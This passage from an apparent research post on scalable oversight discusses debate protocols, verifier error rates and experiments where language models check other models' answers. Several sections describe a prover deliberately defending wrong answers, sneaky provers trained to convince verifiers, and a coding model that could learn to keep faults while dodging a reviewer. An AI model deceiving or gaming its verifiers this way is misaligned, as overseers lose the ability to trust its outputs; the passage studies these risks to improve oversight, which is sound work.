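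Another commenter asks how anyone could measure ε when nobody has the right answers. One reply suggests spending much more time and expertise on some of the questions and comparing the results. It also suggests raising ε until the protocol starts to obstruct useful work, then lowering it a little. The second approach bases the level of protection against false acceptance on how much false rejection the developers will tolerate, so the protection may be insufficient.

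The protocol is also hard to carry out. Bob's list of replaced questions would be too long to write down, so UK AISI proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question as it arises. Checking a random sample of questions can show whether Cliff replaces too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out a strategy for the whole debate in advance. The post doesn't fully solve this problem, and it reports no experiments.

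### Verifiers at the limit of their competence

Without an opponent to point out flaws, a person has to look for them by questioning the model. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, requiring a claim to pass more checks reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The number of checks must therefore be high enough to stay within the limit on false acceptance but low enough to stay within the limit on false rejection.

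A weak verifier may need more checks to limit false acceptances than the limit on false rejections allows. Suppose each check catches a false claim half of the time when the person does it correctly, and the project wants at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. Someone who does 99% of checks correctly needs each claim to pass five checks. If the model always responds adequately, this person is guaranteed to accept at least 95% of true claims. Someone who does 90% of checks correctly needs six checks and is guaranteed to accept only 53% of true claims, so no number of checks can guarantee both limits for them.

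Dividing the work into easier checks can help. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a matrix product with the same total effort. In their example, a person who repeats the whole multiplication does it correctly 93.8% of the time, so they may accept up to 6.2% of wrong products. If they instead run Freivalds' random test five times, they accept at most 3.3% of wrong products and reject at most 8.9% of right ones. These figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is, which Zhang and colleagues did not test on people. With half the assumed load, repeating the multiplication would also keep false acceptance within 5% and false rejection within 10%.

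In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a similar exchange between two language models. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and gives three to five supporting claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. The exchange usually has a limit of 12 turns, and the prover may change its answer. Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. The exchange has no formal guarantee because the verifier doesn't run fixed checks with known error rates. The researchers also assume that the prover sincerely defends its best answer.

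Zhang and colleagues later sorted runs of this kind by whether the prover's first answer was right. The runs covered 198 questions from the GPQA Diamond subset and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it, so r includes right answers that the prover changed.

| Prover / verifier | Questions | First answers that were right | f | r | Accepted answers that were right |
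|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 76% | 15% | 33% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 4% | 46% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 3 of 8 | 43% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 19% | 32% | 75% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 37% | 27% | 59.0% |

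On GPQA Diamond, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was good evidence that an answer was right, though the exact figures depend on the setup. Sedoc and colleagues report a precision of 84.2% for Sonnet and Haiku, with 77% of answers accepted, whereas the runs in the table accepted 55%. The Gemini prover was nearly always right, so its verifier had few wrong answers to catch and rejected many right ones.

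On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's wrong answers than of its right ones. Sedoc and colleagues call this an inversion and suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. But the evidence for an inversion is weak. Accepted answers were right 7.1 percentage points less often than the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.9 points less often to 0.1 points more often. The data support the more cautious conclusion that Haiku's acceptance no longer indicated that an answer was right.

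The stronger pair did better on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. About two in five of the answers Gemini accepted were still wrong. Because both the generator and the verifier had changed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the verifier.

Zhang and colleagues point out that someone has to know which answers are right to see that, on hard questions, accepted answers are no better than the others. Sedoc and colleagues describe this collapse as a warning sign that doesn't require an answer key, but without a key, a project would see only that Haiku accepted fewer answers than before, as a good verifier also would on harder questions. If the coding model starts to work on harder faults, the project therefore needs a new labelled sample to learn whether its reviewer is still useful. It can then escalate the kinds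 of patch that the reviewer can't judge.

A stronger verifier can also reduce false rejections. When Sedoc and colleagues replaced Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier for Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond, the share of accepted answers rose from 57% to 75%, and 97.3% of the accepted answers were still correct. But the GPT-5.5-pro setup allowed up to six attempts per question, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

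Zhang and colleagues also tested a dishonest prover. They told Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA Diamond question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers. It accepted 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance. Haiku had accepted 15% of Sonnet's unintentional mistakes, but those were on questions that were hard for Sonnet, while the deliberately wrong answers covered easy questions too. Sonnet had not been trained against Haiku. Kirchner and colleagues did train their sneaky provers against verifiers, and the provers became much more convincing during training.

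### Right rejections for wrong reasons

All these experiments count a rejection as a success if the output was bad. Recchia and colleagues argue that such successes are weak evidence that an oversight method will work on harder problems, because the judge may have rejected the output without finding its real flaw.

Suppose a model reviewer rejects 950 of 1,000 bad patches, so its false acceptance rate, f, is 5%. It identifies the real fault in 665 of the rejected patches and objects to something harmless in the other 285, such as an unusual variable name. If the coding model stops including these harmless features, the reviewer might accept all 285, and f would rise to 33.5%. The coding model may learn to do this, while keeping the faults, if developers train it on the reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer's objections to harmless features would also lead it to reject good patches.

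To measure the difference, Recchia and colleagues assembled solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. They asked eight language models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, whether each solution was flawed and why. Another model then compared each explanation with the expert's.

Some models were good at judging whether a solution was flawed but worse at identifying the error. On GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-4o matched Claude Opus 4 approximately on the first task but was less able to do the second. No model identified more than 69% of the errors on these questions or 80% on medical ones.

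The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model correctly explained what was wrong with 40% of these arguments, compared with 26% for human experts. The experts often disagreed, so some cases may have been ambiguous. A flawed solution can also have more than one fault, so a reviewer may give a valid reason that differs from the expert's.

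This weakness matters for debate. If a debater attacks a bad patch on false grounds and the judge agrees, the verdict is right, but training rewards the debater for a misleading argument. Recchia and colleagues note that judges might become less accurate on harder questions because the arguments are harder to assess, or because the debaters have learned that honest arguments no longer have an advantage. Verdicts alone can't show which explanation is correct, but notes on the real errors can show whether the debaters are pointing to genuine flaws.

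A reviewer may be right to reject a patch even if it can't produce an input on which the patch fails, so merging the patch would be risky. The project can hold the patch for careful review without counting it as a fault the reviewer has found.
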